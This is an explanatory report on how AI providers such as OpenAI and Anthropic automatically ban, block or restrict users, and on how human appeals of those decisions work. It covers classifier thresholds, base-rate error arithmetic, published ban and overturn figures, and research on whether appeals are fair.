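# Human review of automated denials of access to AI systems

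## What is an automated access denial, and what is a human review of one?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use software to decide who may use those systems and for what. This software, called a screener in this report, closes accounts, blocks requests, estimates users' ages, checks identity documents and sorts applicants for capabilities withheld from the general public. An access denial occurs when a screener refuses, restricts or withdraws a person's access. The denial is wrongful if the person met the company's rules. People who believe they were wrongfully denied access often ask for a human review, in which a person sees the evidence and has the authority to change the outcome.

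A typical complaint is *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, posted on OpenAI's community forum by the user tanwe, who wrote that OpenAI had closed a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". Tanwe recruits staff for cybersecurity jobs and had pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to sort them. The CVs described the candidates' past work with phrases such as "penetration testing" (attacking a client's systems with permission, to find the weak points) and "exploit development" (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and said it would consider no more appeals. Tanwe took the message as a sign that no human had read the appeal, and asked for a human to read it. OpenAI's support team moved the matter to a private ticket and closed the thread.

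None of this proves an error. The public has heard only one side, and OpenAI holds the prompts, the account history and whatever else the screener considered. The form letter is also weak evidence, because someone can read a file carefully and still send one. But wrongful closures do happen. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread started by rvarella, OpenAI's support team acknowledged a "known issue" that had incorrectly deactivated some accounts.

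### Five kinds of denial

A closed account is the most complete denial because the user loses every feature at once. Anthropic gives three reasons for closing one: repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. OpenAI's list also includes signs that somebody else has taken over the account and failure to complete an identity check. A reviewer needs different evidence for each reason. A provider can close an account without finding bad intent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who hid their location and the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they meant harm.

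The provider's rules also determine what counts as a mistake. A screener that denies a harmless user for signing up from an unsupported country has applied the rule correctly, so the denial is not a mistake, even if the rule is a poor one.

A system can block a request without closing the user's account, by refusing the request, slowing it down or passing it to another model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Notices of the switch first appeared in a test version of one tool. A user who gets no notice sees only a weaker answer and may never learn that there was anything to contest. OpenAI's troubleshooting page for Daybreak, its programme for security workers, distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself, which responds but declines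 to help. A reviewer can lift a block on a particular user's request, but a refusal that comes from the model's training is harder to undo for one person.

An age restriction gives an adult the version of a product meant for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates age from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone is active and how long the account has existed. The company can move an account to the teenage version even if its owner gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. The owner keeps the account but loses some features and faces tighter limits on content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. Unlike intent, age can usually be verified with a document.

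An identity check fails when the screener cannot match a person to a document, or a business to its official records. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists causes such as a blurry photo, an expired card and a wrong registration number. A failed check is not evidence of misconduct, but it can harm the user as much as a finding of misconduct would, because other decisions depend on the check.

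One of those decisions is whether to grant a place in a vetted-access programme, which gives approved users capabilities withheld from the public. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individual researchers can apply to do defensive work such as malware analysis, but only organisations can apply to do offensive testing. Testing firms must provide evidence that they do this work, such as an accreditation, or professional certificates together with a redacted report. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Assessing that ability takes more judgment than checking a date of birth. The provider can also withdraw a place, and both companies warn approved users that their legitimate work may still be blocked.

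### Scores, thresholds and the trade between errors

A screener uses signals such as the text of a request, payment details, location, the device, identity documents and the account's history. The software turns these into numbers and combines them into a score for how likely it is that the user or the request breaks a rule. If the score is above a threshold set by the provider, the system acts; otherwise, the user notices nothing.

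Anthropic has published an unusually detailed description of one such system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a component that takes numbers the language model computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. In several tests, they set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. On Anthropic's live traffic, an earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of exchanges, and the new one flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. These rates count exchanges rather than people and include both correct and mistaken refusals, so they do not show how many denials were wrongful.

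Raising a threshold denies fewer legitimate users but lets more misusers through, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The recruiter's CVs and an attacker's notes, for example, share a vocabulary. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone gathering what they need to build a weapon could ask it in the same words, so a system that reads only the wording must sometimes refuse the researcher or answer the other person.

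A provider needs better information to reduce both errors together. Wybitul proposes checking who the user is. OpenAI does something similar. It says in *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* that approved defenders meet fewer refusals from its classifiers, which amounts to a different threshold for people it has vetted.

### Why an accurate screener can be wrong about most of the people it denies

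The following numbers are hypothetical. A service has 10 million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them is a misuser. That proportion is the base rate, the share of a group that really has the trait the screener looks for. The screener catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It then works out like this:

- There are 10,000 misusers. The screener denies 9,000 of them and misses 1,000.
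- There are 9,990,000 other users. The screener denies 0.5% of them, which is 49,950 people.
- Of the 58,950 denials, 49,950 are wrong, or about 85%.

The screener has classified 99.5% of all users correctly, but a screener that never flagged anyone would score 99.9%. A legitimate user has only a 1 in 200 chance of a denial. Most denials are still wrongful because legitimate users outnumber misusers 999 to 1.

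In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of misusers caught and f the share of legitimate users wrongly flagged (the false positive rate), then

share of denials that are wrong = (1 − b) × f ÷ [(1 − b) × f + b × c]

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal, as two further hypothetical cases show.

| Hypothetical case, 10 million users | Misusers denied | Misusers missed | Legitimate users denied | Share of denials that are wrong |
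|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1 in 1,000; catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,950 | 85% |
| Same base rate, higher threshold; catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,995 | 42% |
| Base rate 8 in 100; catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 720,000 | 80,000 | 46,000 | 6% |

With the higher threshold, the provider spares about 45,000 legitimate users but misses 2,000 more misusers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the misusers could do. Letting 2,000 more people get help building a weapon would be far more serious than the nuisance of 2,000 more spammers.

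The base rate of 8 in 100 comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring systems, which draws on earlier studies to estimate that roughly 8% of requests to chatbots are malicious. A few people may send many of these requests, so the share of users who are misusers could still be as low as the assumed 1 in 1,000. The share of denials that are wrong depends heavily on that assumption. With the catch rate and false positive rate of the first case, half of all denials are wrong when about 1 user in 180 is a misuser, and most are right when misusers are more common than that.

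In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well a system can detect network break-ins. Recent tests of detectors for hijacked AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) point the same way, though they did not cover human users. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases, it still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

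In the same experiment, about 12% of the detector's alerts were correct when all the innocent cases were ordinary, but only about 4% were correct when every innocent case resembled an attack. If screeners of people behave similarly, an average false positive rate will understate the risk of false alerts for penetration testers, virologists and recruiters of security staff, whose honest work resembles what the screener is meant to detect.

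A false alert does not have to lead to a denial. A provider can wait for several flags before it closes an account, or have a person check first, and either step could reduce wrongful closures to far below the numbers in the table. Waiting for several flags protects people less if they use the same suspicious words at work every day.

### Appeals, and the things people mistake for them

An appeal is a request for the provider to reconsider a particular denial, while a reapplication is a new request that the provider judges as a separate case. The difference is clearest when the provider caused the loss of access. OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual members of Daybreak, and it invited them to reapply under its current requirements. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical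 issue* (2026), a user who had held access for over a month reported reapplying and being found ineligible. The user wrote that support staff could not restore the earlier approval. The reapplication considered only whether the user qualified now, whereas in an appeal OpenAI would have reviewed whether it was right to remove the access.

A support ticket reaches a helpdesk, whose staff may explain a procedure or fix a page that fails to load but may have no say over the denial. A user, rvarella, opened a ticket and got a standard instruction to appeal. The appeal failed, and support then suggested a second one, which rvarella said the system would not accept. Support finally replied that the responsible team had reviewed the account and left the result unchanged. At least one human was writing these replies, but that person did not make the decision.

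A second automated check can correct many errors without involving a person. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, and regain the adult version if the check succeeds. This check uses new evidence and may well be the better remedy for a mistaken age, but it is not a human review. The second check in Anthropic's weapons classifiers is also automated. A first stage that uses little compute passes about a tenth of traffic to a more accurate second stage.

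### What makes a review human in substance

Laws set their own tests for human review, but a review essentially needs a person who has access to the evidence, time to weigh it and authority to change the result.

Access to the evidence means seeing both what the screener acted on and what the user offers in reply. The recruiter offered job postings, applicant records and the prompts themselves, but a reviewer who saw only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a score could not compare these with what the screener acted on. Access can differ even within one company. Anthropic can open identity records held by Persona to review an appeal. For age checks by another outside firm, Yoti, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* states that Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail and that Yoti deletes the images after the check. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means Anthropic's staff cannot review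 the images.

The time a reviewer spends on each case is harder to observe from outside. A reviewer with only a few seconds per case can do little except confirm the screener's result, and people already tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). A quick rejection does not prove the reviewer rushed, since some files are clear at a glance. But a long record of security work, in which the same command may be an attack or an authorised test, takes a while to read, and the reviewer may need to ask the user about it.

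Of the conditions for a human review, the reviewer's authority to change the result is the one that providers' own rules most clearly exclude in some cases. OpenAI says in *API Organization Verification*, which covers identity and business checks, that results cannot be manually overridden. Persona's *For people verifying their identity* directs users back to the business that requested the check, because Persona cannot approve, re-run or override that business's decision. A user may therefore reach a helpful person at either company who cannot change the result.

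## What can a denied user do today, and how often does it work?

A user who loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can usually ask for another decision, but how depends on what the company denied. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept appeals against account closures. Each also runs a vetted-access programme for security work, but neither company's help pages describe a way to appeal a rejection, so the applicant has to apply again or retry the identity check. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it overturns. About one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from about one in 30 in 2025.

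### The routes compared

To appeal a ban on a Claude account, the user must log in with that account and fill out a form. Anthropic states that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, and warns that replies are slower than usual. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review. Someone who has received only a warning can contest it by email. Businesses that use Claude through its API (the interface that lets other software use the model) may have particular reason to do so, because Anthropic bases their warnings on violations across the whole API account, which a few end users may have caused.

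When OpenAI closes an account, it emails the user a notice with an appeal link. A user who cannot open the email can use a form on OpenAI's website, and one who never received a notice can contact the help centre by chat. OpenAI asks for the account's identifiers, any relevant context about its use, the dates of any suspected break-in, and details of card charges the user does not recognise. These questions suit someone whose account was hacked better than they suit the recruiter tanwe, whose useful evidence was an explanation of particular prompts. A user who does not know which prompts caused the closure has to guess what to explain.

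Users whose OpenAI accounts were deactivated over a missed age check have a simpler remedy. They can complete the check through a reactivation link, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. Adults verify themselves, while users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to do it. In Italy, customers have 60 days to finish the check before OpenAI disables the account.

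| Denial | Company | Route | Human review promised | Time limit for an answer | Reasons promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Claude account | Anthropic | Appeal form, after logging in with the banned account | Safeguards team "can further investigate" | None | No |
| Claude organisation on hold | Anthropic | Button to request a review | Safeguards team takes another look | None | No |
| Warning about use of Claude | Anthropic | Email | Not stated | None | No |
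| Refused place in the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | New application after seven days | Not stated for most applicants | Targets of two days (defensive work) and two weeks (offensive testing) | No |
| Closed OpenAI account | OpenAI | Link in the closure email, or a web form | "Our team will review your request" | None | No |
| Failed Daybreak verification | OpenAI | Another attempt, if the system offers one | No, and Support cannot override the result | None | No, and Support cannot describe the checks |
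| Account closed for a missed age check | OpenAI | Complete the check | Not stated | None; processing "may take a few days" | The missed deadline is itself the reason |

OpenAI's "our team will review" comes closest here to a promise of human review, but OpenAI does not commit to having a person read the file, since the team could use software to answer appeals. Anthropic's wording is weaker because it says only that a team "can" investigate, which leaves the team free not to.

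Some users mainly want their work back. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account without contacting anyone, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. When OpenAI's support team refused to restore rvarella's account, it pointed to a privacy portal where the user could request a copy of the data. Recovering old conversations helps someone with years of notes in an account, but not someone who needs to keep using the service for work.

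### Applying again for vetted access

Anthropic recommends reapplying to its Cyber Verification Program if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. It also suggests checking whether the applicant used the wrong account, or verified as an individual instead of a business or the reverse. In these cases, a new application may well be better than an appeal, because the refusal was probably right on the evidence Anthropic had. The wait is short for defensive work, but applicants for offensive testing currently wait longer than the two-week target because demand is high. An organisation that asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one receives the lower one while the review continues.

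Reapplying is less useful to someone who sent good evidence the first time. Anthropic tells applicants in general terms what it finds persuasive, for example that a link to a public registry counts for more than a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. But it does not promise to tell a refused applicant which item fell short, or to give the new application to a different reviewer. Reapplying also does not help an independent penetration tester, because the offensive tier is closed to individuals.

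Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It describes no way to appeal a withdrawal. A firm that has built client work around the programme could lose more from a withdrawal than from an initial refusal, and new certificates would not resolve the dispute because it would be about what the firm's staff had done.

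OpenAI gives its support staff less discretion. It says that if verification for Daybreak fails, Support cannot override the decision, grant access or give details about the checks behind it. Withholding those details makes the checks harder for an impostor to beat, but it also leaves honest applicants unable to tell whether they failed because of a poor scan or are permanently barred.

OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to protect their accounts with a physical security key by 1 October 2026, and it can withdraw approval from anyone whose account no longer has one, regardless of how they have used Daybreak. Adding a key does not restore approval. The member must complete identity verification again, and OpenAI does not guarantee the result.

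### Two errors that OpenAI admitted in 2026

On its status page, OpenAI acknowledged that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The times given here come from Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), an outside copy of the status entry. OpenAI announced at 14:20 UTC on 5 June that it had identified a problem with account access. An hour later it described the problem as wrongful suspensions, and at 19:09 it reported that it had restored access, though repairs to subscriptions and credits were still under way. OpenAI did not say in the entry how many accounts were affected.

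The company made this repair in bulk, without waiting for each user to appeal. Some users had appealed already, and an early appeal may have done them no good. In the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an OpenAI support worker sympathised with a user, Madbaron, whose appeal might have gone through "before the broader fix was rolled out". The worker added that an account still under suspension probably needed an individual review. (The worker dated the mass suspension to 5 July, apparently a slip for 5 June.)

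rvarella, whose closure OpenAI upheld, had received the notice on 5 June and described the first answer to the appeal as an automated rejection. Either the fault never touched that account and the closure was right, or OpenAI missed one of its own mistakes, and the public exchange does not settle which.

The June fault shows a limit of reviewing appeals one at a time. A reviewer who opens one file sees an account, a label and perhaps a score. The file may not show that the same fault put the same label on many other accounts that morning. Someone monitoring total closures and appeals could notice the pattern at once.

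More complaints followed in late June. A user in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* quoted an email in which OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI reversed at least one individual closure after the June repair. Other users who lost accounts during the same days suspected a fault in billing or fraud detection, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in those threads.

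The second error OpenAI admitted was the verification fault that led it to remove some individual members from Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier. OpenAI wrote, "This was our error". A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026) reported losing access on 19 August.

OpenAI apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the fault had cancelled valid approvals or approved people who did not meet the requirements. If it cancelled valid approvals, the removals were wrongful denials, and a member who applied again and failed has lost access that OpenAI had rightly granted. If it approved people by mistake, OpenAI withdrew their access when it found out, and the new refusal may be the first correct decision in that member's case.

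After the two errors, OpenAI gave the June users their accounts back, but the Daybreak members had to reapply. They saw a refusal screen with instructions to contact support if they thought the result was a mistake. According to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one member did so, and support called the outcome a "definitive eligibility result".

### Do people read the appeals?

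Many users who lose an appeal believe that no person read it. Vetalsmirnov reported in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* that an appeal was rejected within seconds. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of more than three years wrote that every appeal got the same automated reply. A rejection pasted into *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans* includes the phrase "After carefully reviewing your account". The user who complained there about templated answers had seen no evidence of the violation.

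New complaints about ChatGPT account closures appeared in November 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), described a user of about four years who reported two rejections, one after a few minutes and one after about a minute. Another user waited roughly an hour. The Chinese site IT之家, in *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*, noted that OpenAI had not explained the closures or said how many people they affected. It also cautioned that the known cases did not prove that the closures were a single mass action or that they were mistakes.

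These are users' claims, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked the timings. If the timings are right, software probably decided the fastest cases, because a person could hardly read an account's history in a few seconds. A reply that took an hour could have come from a person or from software, and so could a form letter. Even a refusal by software may be correct, and people who got their accounts back have less reason to post on a forum than people who are angry about losing.

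Forum threads therefore don't show how often appeals succeed. Working that out requires the number of appeals and the number of overturns, both of which Anthropic publishes.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes its counts every half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The rates in the last three columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

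| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals | Overturns per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

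From late 2025 to early 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both grew nearly eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. An appeal was therefore roughly three times as likely to succeed in early 2026, even though Anthropic was receiving about 2,200 appeals a day.

The jump has several possible causes. Anthropic's screeners may have made more mistakes per ban, or its reviewers may have become more willing to restore accounts. One faulty batch of bans could have produced thousands of successful appeals. The mix of bans may also have shifted toward ones that are easier to appeal, since an appeal over a misread location is probably easier to win than one over a long record of abuse. Anthropic did widen its description of what it enforces, from only the Usage Policy in its reports for 2024 and early 2025 to include its terms of service and its rules on supported regions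 from the late 2025 report onward. But the overturn rate in that report was still about 3%, so the wider description does not explain the later jump by itself.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether it has decided all the appeals it counts. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the 398,000 were still waiting at the end of June, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 13%, not 10.6%. Some people may also have appealed more than once or held several of the banned accounts, so the totals for appeals and bans may be higher than the number of people involved.

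Anthropic does not break these totals down by the reason for the ban, or report how long appeals took or whether a person or a program decided them. It also does not explain why it overturned 42,000 bans, so it is unclear from the worldwide totals alone whether the successful users had been misclassified, had sent new documents, or had been given a second chance. Anthropic publishes separate reports under EU law on how it handles complaints about certain features of Claude.ai.

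About 96 or 97 of every 100 Anthropic bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. Some of those accounts surely belonged to spammers who had no interest in defending them. Others may have belonged to honest people who missed the notice, opened another account or thought an appeal was pointless. Working out how often Anthropic bans people wrongly would require knowing how many accounts were in each group.

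### Overturns as a floor

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful decisions, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. The paper is theoretical and uses no data from any platform. It concerns posts that automated systems remove from social media, but most of the reasoning also applies to bans.

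Suppose a platform removes D posts, and an unknown number of them, F, broke no rule by the platform's own standard. After appeals, it restores R of the D posts. If the platform restores a post only when it accepts that the removal was wrong on the original evidence, and each removal is counted once, then F is at least R.

This argument holds regardless of who appealed. If only determined people did, or only those who could write good English, R is smaller and the floor is lower, but F still cannot fall below it. Estimating F would require the people who appealed to resemble those who did not.

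Not every restoration is a true concession. The second reviewer may be mistaken, the user may have supplied new evidence, the policy may have changed, or the platform may have restored a post as a gesture of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues write ε for the share of restorations that concede nothing, so the floor becomes

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

They then compare the floor with a promise. A platform may declare in advance an error budget b, the largest share of removals it will accept as wrong. It has missed its target if

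(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

In the paper's example, a platform makes one million removals and has an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 removals. It reverses 47,000, which concedes an error rate of 4.7%. To show that it stayed within budget, it would have to show that at least 17,000 of those reversals were not true concessions. That is 36.2% of all its reversals, the break-even value of ε. Readers can judge whether a platform could be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants without knowing the real ε.

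The check also works before all the appeals are in. The number of reversals can only rise, so this platform would cross the 3% threshold after about 64% of its eventual reversals, and later appeals could not change that finding.

This check can show that a platform missed its error target, but not that it met it. If the platform had reversed 20,000 removals, it would have conceded an error rate of 2%, but the true rate could still have been above its 3% target, because many of the uncontested removals might also have been wrong. A platform can even pass the check by rejecting more appeals, so Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading a fall in reversals as an improvement. Reviewers who misunderstand a rule in the same way as the screener also reduce reversals, without intending to, because they uphold mistakes they should catch.

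### Why the check does not fit Anthropic's figures

If every overturn in early 2026 corrected a mistake, and all the overturned bans were issued in those same months, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, which is 0.37% of the accounts it banned in that period. If only half the overturns corrected mistakes, the minimum is 21,000.

The true number of wrongful bans could be far larger. If 1% of bans were wrongful, or 114,000, then about 37% of the wrongly banned users got their accounts back, but if 10% were wrongful, or 1.14 million, fewer than 4% did. Both rates are consistent with everything Anthropic has published. Even if Anthropic had granted all 398,000 appeals, it would have overturned only 3.5% of bans, so the number of overturned bans could not have shown that 10% were wrongful.

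Applying the 10.6% appeal success rate to all 11.4 million bans gives about 1.2 million wrongful bans. This assumes that users who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did. The estimate may be too high, because spammers with many disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, or too low if Anthropic's reviewers rejected many good appeals.

The formal check needs more information than Anthropic provides, partly because Anthropic counts bans and overturns by calendar period. A user banned in December 2025 and restored in February 2026 counts as a ban in one report and an overturn in the next. Agarwal and colleagues require a platform to follow one group of decisions and count only reversals of those decisions, whenever they occur. Because bans grew eightfold between reports, mixing the groups could distort the ratio.

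Anthropic has also declared no error target in these reports, and whether its 42,000 overturns show too many errors depends on the target. If the target were at most 0.1% of bans, or 11,400 wrongful bans, the overturns would show that Anthropic had missed it, unless about 73% of them were granted for reasons other than a mistaken ban. The same overturns would not show whether Anthropic had met a target of 1%. Combining every type of ban in one total makes the error rate harder to judge, because a company might reasonably accept more errors when it closes suspected spam accounts than when it accuses people of planning a crime.

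New evidence seems to be the most serious difficulty for AI companies. When a social media platform reviews a deleted post, the post itself is usually most of the evidence, so the second reviewer has much the same information as the first system. A penetration tester who appeals a ban may send a contract in which the client authorised the attack. If the company then restores the account, both the ban, which was based on the prompts alone, and the reversal may have been right. Agarwal and colleagues treat the reversal as a new decision, which does not count towards the floor. Yet one of the main reasons to appeal is to supply facts that the screener never had, so the share of overturns in which the company concedes no error could be much higher for AI accounts than for posts. Anthropic could settle this by separating overturns based on the original record from those based on new evidence.

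### Success rates outside AI

In two other fields, people who contest a denial win more often than Anthropic's users do. One is social media, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints about their moderation. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for the law's first two years. Users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

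That is almost three times Anthropic's rate for early 2026 and about ten times its rate for 2025. The difference does not show that Anthropic bans more accurately or reviews more harshly, because the European total covers many platforms and many kinds of decision. Restoring a user suspected of building malware is riskier than restoring a harmless photo, so a company may reasonably ask for stronger proof.

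Medicare Advantage plans, which are private US health plans that the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people, often require approval before a treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, patients appeal only a small share of refusals, but most of those who appeal win. This suggests that many patients who didn't appeal might also have won, although patients and doctors may choose their strongest cases to appeal. Anthropic's users also rarely appeal, but most of their appeals fail, so there is less reason to think that many of the users who didn't appeal would have won.

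A company may also be wrong when it refuses to overturn a decision. The Digital Services Act lets users take some disputes to outside settlement bodies, which have no stake in the platform's original decision. Agarwal and colleagues report Commission figures for the first half of 2025 that cover more than 1,800 disputes. The outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is a tiny number of disputes compared with 165 million complaints, and users chose which cases to bring, so the rate among all rejected complaints could be much lower.

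## Why offer an appeal to a person, and for which denials?

Most people whom Anthropic bans never appeal, and most of those who do are unsuccessful, so a company could reasonably ask whether an appeals desk is worth running. The four main arguments for running one are that appeals correct errors, limit the harm to users, help the provider find where its screener fails, and make its decisions easier to accept. The evidence is much stronger for some of these arguments than for others.

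### Correcting errors and limiting harm

An appeal can correct an error that nobody at the company is looking for. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, and many of those users would presumably have stayed banned without a way to object. But an appeal helps only the people who make one. When OpenAI wrongly suspended accounts in June 2026, its bulk repair could also reach users who had never complained. An appeal also corrects an error only if the reviewer has information the screener lacked or weighs the same facts better.

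How much a correction matters depends on what the user lost. Someone who used a chatbot for recipes can easily switch to another, while a freelancer who needs it to finish a client's work by Friday may lose the client. The freelancer needs a fast answer as much as an accurate one, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a deadline for answering an appeal against a closed account.

People who test AI systems for flaws have particular reason to worry about losing access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it copied existing work, without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on payment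 cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

Such researchers often need the same accounts for their other work, so the fear of losing one can deter them from studying a sensitive topic. According to Longpre and colleagues, some study milder attacks than they otherwise would, or share their findings only with close contacts. This also harms the public, because dangerous flaws stay hidden for longer. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone who avoided the field because of the risk, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

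### Learning where the screener fails

A provider that bans an honest user rarely learns of its mistake, because the ban prevents it from seeing later behaviour that might have shown the user was honest. A successful appeal supplies some of this missing information. For example, if penetration testers won half their appeals and everyone else won one in twenty, the provider would know which part of its screener to fix, and the fix would also help testers who had never appealed.

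People who appeal are not typical of the people denied, so a provider that wants to measure its overall error rate would do better to have staff review a random sample of denials, including uncontested ones. But the sample lacks the users' explanations, which often reveal mistakes.

Users also complain about the rules themselves. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, studied how people write appeals against social media moderation. Participants disputed the decisions but also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and inconsistency across the system. A reviewer who can only restore or refuse one account cannot act on such complaints, so the provider learns from them only if somebody passes them on.

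### Do appeals make a denial easier to accept?

Psychologists have long found that people judge a decision partly by the procedure behind it. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which a group had to divide something among its members. Participants thought the result was fairer if they could correct or appeal it. The paper also cites research which found that people consider an appeal fairer when a new decision-maker hears it.

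The 2020 study by Vaccaro and colleagues is closer to the situation of a banned AI user. In a large online experiment, they compared several forms of appeal against an unfavourable moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made people see the decision-making as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, which the researchers called surprising. The study may have missed a smaller effect, but its result gives companies reason to doubt that an appeal form will calm their angriest users.

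A newer experiment found a clear demand for appeals. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether the system offered an explanation, a human assessment from the start, a human re-review after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

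| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human assessment available from the start | 12.9 |
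| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued the re-review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If they wanted appeals only to fix mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value an appeal as a sign of respect. They also note that people may doubt whether appeals work in a bad system, or may take the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system makes fewer errors than stated. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

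People also made little distinction, a difference of 3 points, between a person who sees every application and one who sees only those the AI has passed. In the second arrangement nobody looks at the applications the AI rejects, so how reassuring people find an arrangement is evidently a poor guide to how well it would protect them.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. The job seekers were choosing a system before it had judged them, whereas the moderation study looked at decisions that had already gone against the user. People may well want the option to appeal and still find a rejection unfair. The hiring study also asked about hypothetical choices, and its appeals required no time or effort from the applicant.

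How an appeal works also matters. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyons and others, *What's the Appeal?* (2022), in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who the reviewer was. In Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues' *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), people from communities harmed by moderation designed their own remedies in workshops, and asked for better communication, more compassion and representation for people like them.

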